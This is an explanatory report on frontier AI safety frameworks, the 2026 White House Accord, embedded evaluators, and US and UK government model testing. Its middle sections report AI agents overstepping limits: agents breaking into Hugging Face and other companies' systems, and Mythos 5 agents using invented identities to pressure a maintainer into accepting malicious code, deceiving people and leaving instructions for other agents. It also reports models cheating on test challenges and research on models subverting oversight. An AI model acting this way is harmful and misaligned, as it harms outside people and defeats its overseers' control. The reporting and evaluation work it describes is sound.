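Anthropic's framework consisted of the if-then commitments that later frameworks copied. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a threshold for biological weapons. If a model could substantially help a person with only basic scientific training make such a weapon, Anthropic had to apply a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection of the model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This is good evidence that the framework affected what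 Anthropic did, since the safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless questions.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The 16 companies that signed at Seoul included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that in extreme cases they had also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

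By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Most of the new ones appeared around the deadline the signatories had accepted, the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This timing suggests that the pledge made a difference. The largest developers might have published something eventually anyway, because the EU's AI Act was already law and its code of practice was on the way, but smaller companies had less reason to hurry.

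At least four of the 16 original signatories had therefore published no framework by late 2025, more than half a year after the deadline. The number is higher if some of the twelve companies with frameworks were not among the original 16. A company might have an unpublished framework, and those that sign the EU code can give theirs to the AI Office without making it public. But signatories promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks, so an unpublished one does not fulfil the promise.

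### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework is much easier than writing one that limits what the company can do. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

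A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can't easily dismiss a measure they lack as impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
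| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for overseeing risk. Banks ordinarily have both, and AI developers could adopt them without new research.

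Every company also scored below 25% on risk tolerance, meaning the amount and likelihood of harm it is prepared to accept. The frameworks often set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no way to measure them. If a developer can decide what "severe" means after seeing the test results, it can nearly always conclude that a model falls below the threshold. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and offered little against loss of control beyond descriptions of their research.

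The low scores SaferAI gave companies need some qualification. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the lead author of the paper they adapted the criteria from, so companies were graded on whether they followed SaferAI's own model of good risk management. Stelling and colleagues also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. And they graded what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Still, the study is good evidence that the frameworks leave companies a great deal of discretion, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also suggests.

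### Which frameworks have tightened or loosened

The most important change since then came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic, the company that had scored highest, released version 3.0 of its policy without the commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes earlier versions as saying that the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

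One argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while its rivals continue, the dangerous models get built anyway and the careful developer loses influence over the industry. A company that would not pause is also more honest if it stops saying that it would. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the promise, and a pledge to pause only matters if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now think that no developer's safety promises are worth much.

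Anthropic did not strictly breach its policy, which always allowed revisions. Whether it kept the Seoul pledge is harder to judge, because the pledge included a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company could not sufficiently mitigate. But as long as each company decides for itself what "sufficiently" means, it would be difficult to prove that any of them had broken that promise.

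Other parts of Anthropic's policy became stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and outside review. These additions make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, although the deletion gives the company more freedom.

The other leading developers have also both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind tightened its framework that September, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Overall, companies now look for more kinds of risk and publish more information, but make fewer firm promises about stopping.

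### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of "controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
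- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal and external checkers and make sure the company deals with what they find.

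Several companies that signed in 2023 did not sign the Accord. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own models, so the Accord leaves out two substantial developers that signed in 2023.

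The Accord is about how a company supervises itself, whereas the 2023 commitments mostly listed things to do to models and tell the public.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | New models more powerful than existing ones | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Outsiders' role | Attack the model to find flaws | Assess whether the company's controls work |
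| Internal oversight | Trust and safety teams | A checking team and an independent board committee |
| Models that break into other systems | Test for hacking ability | Have controls to prevent it |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | No specific promise |
| Public reporting | Abilities, limits and safety tests | No specific promise |
| Bias, privacy, children, labelling of AI content | Yes | No specific promise |
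| Relation to law | Applies until regulation replaces it | "It may make sense to codify these steps" over time |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in some respects. The earlier commitments had no equivalent of its board committee, and a red-teamer who finds a flaw in a model does not learn whether the company would have caught it. Outsiders can also check the promise on hacking unusually easily, because the victim of a break-in may notice it. Several signatories had already disclosed such incidents before they signed.

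But a company could put all four layers in place and publish nothing about the results. Under the 2023 commitments, a company that published nothing about its safety tests was at least breaking a promise.

### Dates for the Accord's promises

The Accord itself contained no deadlines. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. According to CNA (2026), the White House announced these dates afterwards:

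- By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The board meeting is therefore a goal, while the White House described the other dates as things the companies had agreed or committed to.

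It is a little odd that a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would presumably check. An early start makes sense because hiring takes time. An experienced auditor could also help the company write better standards, but the auditor would then be checking its own work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the Accord requires. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own staff, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see how a company trains its models, which warnings its monitors raise and what its staff worry about, while an outside tester with access only to a finished model has to infer all of this from the model's behaviour.

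Anthropic was the first to deliver. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

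METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't make them leave.

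OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, who need approval to interview staff |
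| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | A narrower survey than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will ask whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The team will publish two reports. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information,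 but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something that an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter anyone with something awkward to report. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme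 a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week there he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, but their account of the restrictions matches what the assessors have published.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. This is fair for a pilot, but Altman's promise did not depend on any industry standard, and Anthropic had already given METR much broader access a month earlier.

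Access also isn't much use without enough time to investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days there and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. The new assessments last weeks or months, which should help even where access is limited.

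The assessors' independence varies too. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, which is closer to contract work than to an audit. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

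It is too early to judge either programme by its results. The access itself is a real change from the 2023 commitments, under which a company could invite outsiders to attack a finished model and tell them nothing else. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic's announcement came amid concern that leading developers could influence supposedly independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. On publication and access, METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than any of the terms at OpenAI.

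### The case for the Accord and the case against it

Supporters can point out that the Accord commits competitors with very different views on safety to the same structure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The National Law Review argues that banks and public companies already use the same sequence of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight. It adds that a duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them may outlast a detailed technical rule, which could be obsolete within a year.

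The board committee could matter most when safety conflicts with sales, because managers who want to release a model have reasons to play down a bad test result. Under the Accord, the result should reach directors who do not run the product. How much this helps depends on how secure those directors are. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace them because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

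The Accord could also become a draft for legislation. Its signatories have accepted in principle that every company training frontier models should have an external audit, so they will find it harder to tell Congress that such audits are impossible. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The people behind the Accord therefore disagree about whether it should lead to regulation or replace it. Lyon describes governments turning to voluntary environmental programmes when stricter measures are politically out of reach, which is a reason to expect the Accord to replace regulation.

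Critics object mainly to the external audit, because the Accord doesn't define who may carry it out or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. The Accord doesn't rule this out. Two companies could also meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, as the contrast between METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI already shows. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if the government demanded them. But the gap is real, and The National Law Review, which is more sympathetic to the Accord, also calls it the principal weakness.

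OpenAI counts its assessment programme towards its commitments under the Accord. The Accord asks for an assessment of whether a company's controls work, but much of the four assessors' work will be research on how models behave. Apollo's work on whether OpenAI could detect subversion is a test of controls, and so is a second METR assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of that assessment. thezvi objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

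The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one of the three areas where Wang and colleagues recommended changes, and partly in a second. It suits its signatories better, because it concerns companies that train or deploy frontier models, and even Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, releases its own models. It is also somewhat more precise, since each company now has dates to meet, but no one has defined what makes a control "robust". It does no better than the 2023 commitments on public verification. Any reporter can ask on 1 January whether a signatory has hired an auditor, but if the auditor finds something serious, the company has promised to tell only its own board committee.

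## Government testing of models before release

Private evaluators such as METR see only what a developer agrees to show them, and they generally lack the government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. American government testers have that knowledge, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, can't demand a model or block its release. All five leading American developers have nonetheless agreed to let CAISI test their models.

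### How a test works

Government testing of a model starts with an agreement between the company and the government. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the renegotiated versions are memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends to do and which courts usually would not enforce. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research.

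CAISI's announcement of the May 2026 agreements gave no confidentiality terms. The June 2026 White House order, which set up a separate scheme, lists the protections that developers want when they hand over an unreleased model. They include nondisclosure rules, limits on how officials use the model, safeguards for intellectual property and precautions against theft by insiders.

The developer then gives testers access, often to a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers can't tell whether it is able to, and a user who gets around the refusals could use any ability it has. Testers can examine the safeguards separately by trying to break them.

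To test a model's hacking skills, testers often use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

Biological and chemical tests are harder to run, because nobody can check a weapon recipe by making the weapon. Testers can have experts mark the model's answers to questions, or they can measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using the model. Suppose 20 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and 20 others attempt it with only a search engine. If eight succeed in the first group and four in the second, the uplift is 20 percentage points, though with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. On 24 November, CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating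 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to such studies. A month earlier, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026).

Some of this work has to be secret because a good set of questions about weapons would help someone trying to build one. The agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST.

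CAISI gives its findings to the developer. Under the agreements, the developer decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, restrict the release, delay it or change nothing.

### A published example

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows the kind of result these tests produce. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model in June 2026 with weights that anyone can download, so CAISI could test it without an agreement. The assessment therefore did not include the confidential steps, such as returning the findings to the developer before release.

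CAISI combined several hacking benchmarks into one score, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead would solve it about 76% of the time, and a model 400 points ahead about 91%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and less capable than newer American models such as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Z.ai had published no hacking results, so the public could not have learned this from the developer.

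The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. The agreement between two government teams is decent evidence that the ranking is right, but weaker evidence of what the model could do for a real attacker, because both teams used practice tasks.

CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was broader. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, it used nine public benchmarks in subjects from mathematics to cybersecurity, plus an internal test of translating software tools between programming languages. Internal tests are useful because the answers to public ones may have been in a model's training data.

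### What CAISI has published and what companies changed

CAISI has published reports on only a small share of the 40-plus evaluations it had completed by May 2026. In late 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of the later public reports that name a model are about Chinese models.

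In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, and to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 30 June about the reported halt, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, although work on methods, such as DualChem and the draft on uplift, was still coming out.

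The best evidence that testing has changed products comes from the companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker get past its protections, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after American and British testers found ways around them. Both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but each described a specific flaw and how it was addressed, which is much more convincing than a general claim that testing helped.

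Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK's AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have found fewer problems, or its findings may have stayed confidential. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is the main drawback of testing without publishing the results.

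### The order of 2 June 2026

The June executive order added a second testing route, which is run mainly by security agencies and covers only models' hacking abilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set it up.

The scheme has several parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold on it.
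2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

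The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected hospitals and banks on 1 August and to everyone on 1 September, the government's access could begin on 2 July. The May draft had set the period at 90 days, and some in the industry pushed to cut it to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so the final length was a compromise.

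CAISI has a weak position under the order, which never mentions it and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times, some administration officials thought the order directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The benchmark covers only hacking, so tests for biological and chemical risks still depend on CAISI's separate agreements.

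Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't see the threshold its model might cross. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, predicts that this will leave companies unsure which models the scheme covers. A company can ask, but the answer may come late in development, when changing the release plan is expensive.

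The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. However, an extra assessor would take time, and a 30-day window leaves little to spare.

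The order rules out a licence requirement, but later that month the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Transformer describes the action against Anthropic as an export control. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but that its evaluation had little influence on the decision.

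The testing agreements give CAISI no veto, so the company decides whether to release a model. But a developer that hands over a model also shows the government what the model can do, and officials with other powers may act on that. If developers come to expect this, they will have a reason to share less. Hindustan Times reported that analysts already thought the order could affect release plans if companies feared that security officials would judge their models risky.

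### What is reported of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not say which measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it.

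The administration has not published the text, and in November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The account below therefore relies on press reports, chiefly Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, which draws on people familiar with the process and on other outlets' reporting.

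| Reported term | What is unclear |
| --- | --- |
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | Officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" |
| A developer may submit a model for up to 30 days before release | Whether the period still runs back from the release to trusted partners, as in the order |
| Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible | How much a company may change a model after the review |
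| Officials from several parts of the administration run the review | Who decides if they disagree |
| The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees' access is limited | Whether the limit applies to the developer's own staff |

The last term could matter a lot because companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before release. A secret unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the framework restricts developers' staff during the review, it would cover some of that internal use, which most testing schemes leave out. But that is Nolan's tentative reading of one reported phrase.

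When a government agency asks for a nearly finished model, its testers examine something close to what the public will get, whereas results from an early version might not apply to the final one. But a serious flaw found two weeks before launch is much harder to fix than one found earlier, and by then the company has customers and investors waiting.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or repair the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion may reflect the limits of a voluntary scheme, since the open models that most worry the US government come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to take part. But the scheme could still have included American developers of open models. Nolan found that some of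 them were unsure whether they could submit an open model and feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Like CAISI, AISI relies on developers to give it access, but Britain spends far more on testing American models than the United States does. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while AP puts the budget gap at about eight to one.

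AISI also publishes more about named models. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. AISI reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. This let outsiders compare Anthropic's description of its own model with a government's. Other agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also use AISI's findings in their work.

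America's CAISI and Britain's AISI have agreed to share research and test models together, so developers that operate in both countries can't easily treat the two institutes as separate. The agreement also gives the American government some benefit from Britain's spending.

### Nineteen unauthorised actions

In July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges by giving seven models a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

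| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent deceptive messages to other people and left instructions for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used some of these instructions. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but admitted that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert humans.

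The agents did not break out of their test environment, because AISI had given them internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at full strength, and had not told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led an agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It stopped every run within an hour.

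It is unclear how far these results apply to Mythos 5 in ordinary use. Nine of the 43 runs, about one in five, were bad, but the runs weren't independent because most of the actions belonged to one connected episode and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The public never had access to the models in that configuration. AISI also couldn't establish when the main agent understood that its targets were real. AISI asked METR for an outside review and is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

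The AISI incident shows that testing itself carries a risk. Testers remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, which makes a testing laboratory one of the places where accidents are most likely. In a similar case, according to Nolan, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after Irregular, a private testing firm, misconfigured an evaluation. If a government requires more testing by more organisations, it will also need rules for how they contain the models.

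Within about ten days, AISI published an account of its own mistakes that gave other testers more warning about a setup AISI says had been common practice.

### What a few weeks of testing can show

Testing is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a realistic network without help, it has that ability, even if the test had flaws. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, and users may find a better method a month after release.

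Evaluators need to check even successful results. NIST reported that CAISI reviewed transcripts of models working on 40 capture-the-flag challenges and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online and one in which o3 had done so. Counting those as solved would have overstated the models' hacking ability, though a real attacker would also look things up.

Small samples limit what testers can conclude. CAISI's preliminary score for the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and NIST gave that score a wider margin of uncertainty than other models' scores. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 points for ten times as many tasks.

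Rare behaviour is the hardest to find. If a model takes a dangerous unauthorised action in one run out of 100, testers who run it 35 times, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, have only a 30% chance of seeing it. The five models that behaved well in AISI's test averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs could still produce nine clean ones. The table above is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 misbehaves, but only weak evidence that the other models don't.

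Tests also become less informative as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's hacking suites, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Once a model solves every task, its score shows only that its ability is at or above the top of the scale. The NSA's classified benchmark will have the same problem unless someone keeps making it harder. Models can also increasingly tell tests from real use, and a longer test won't necessarily fix that.

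A 30-day review is most useful for finding particular flaws that a developer can fix and for warning defenders about new hacking abilities. It provides little evidence that a model is safe overall. The agreements also allow tests after release, which helps because testers can return when users discover abilities that nobody had noticed.

### Whether to make testing compulsory

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Its requirements would depend on a developer's size and include risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

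The bill would require frontier developers to submit to review by "independent verification organizations", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California uses the same term for its approved auditors. The bill would not require companies to give their models to CAISI or the NSA. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, says the government would license the verifiers, hold them to a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor. Fathom wants the bill changed so that the government could act before a catastrophe is imminent.

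Competition between verifiers could improve their methods, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient one. The threat of losing its licence would deter a verifier from being lenient only if someone could prove the leniency, and the evidence may appear only after an accident.

The bill is also tied to the question of whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. For three years, the larger draft it came from would override state laws on how companies build models, and the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. A separate bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would establish CAISI permanently in law and keep testing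 voluntary, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

One argument for keeping testing voluntary is that the present arrangement already gives government staff access to all five leading American developers. Companies have been willing to supply models without safeguards partly because a bad result doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. If it did, they might provide only what the law required, and their lawyers would argue about every test. Testing methods also change within months, as the saturated benchmarks show, so a law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. Trump's adviser David Sacks has warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment whoever runs it.

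Voluntary testing has involved more government control than its defenders suggest. In August five Democratic senators called the administration's handling of Anthropic and OpenAI "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework in law. They argued that customers abroad might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without explanation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is usually sceptical of AI regulation, described the secret framework as a "de facto licensing regime". The senators and Thierer disagree about how much to regulate, but both object to unwritten rules, which a statute would at least put in writing.

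A government could make testing mandatory without requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. American carmakers must meet federal safety standards, but they certify their own cars and don't need approval before selling them. The government also crash-tests some cars itself and publishes the results. A similar law for AI could require developers to give testers access, publish a summary of the findings and explain how they responded, while leaving the release decision with the company.

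Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on CAISI's findings, and the White House can stop CAISI from publishing them. These have been bigger problems than lack of access at the five largest developers, though a voluntary arrangement can't guarantee that access will last or that newcomers will join. A law that required only access would not make anyone act on the findings or prevent the White House from blocking their publication.

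In November, New York launched the first state-run AI testing programme, at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. They will therefore be able to check a developer's claims about a released model, but not warn anyone about an unreleased one.

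## How developers and agencies share warnings

News of a test result or a near accident protects other people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A developer whose new model is unusually good at hacking may need to warn banks and hospitals, and an agency that catches foreign hackers using AI may need to warn developers. American law requires few of these warnings, so most go through voluntary channels, which companies use only if they trust that a warning won't lead to a lawsuit or a fine against them.

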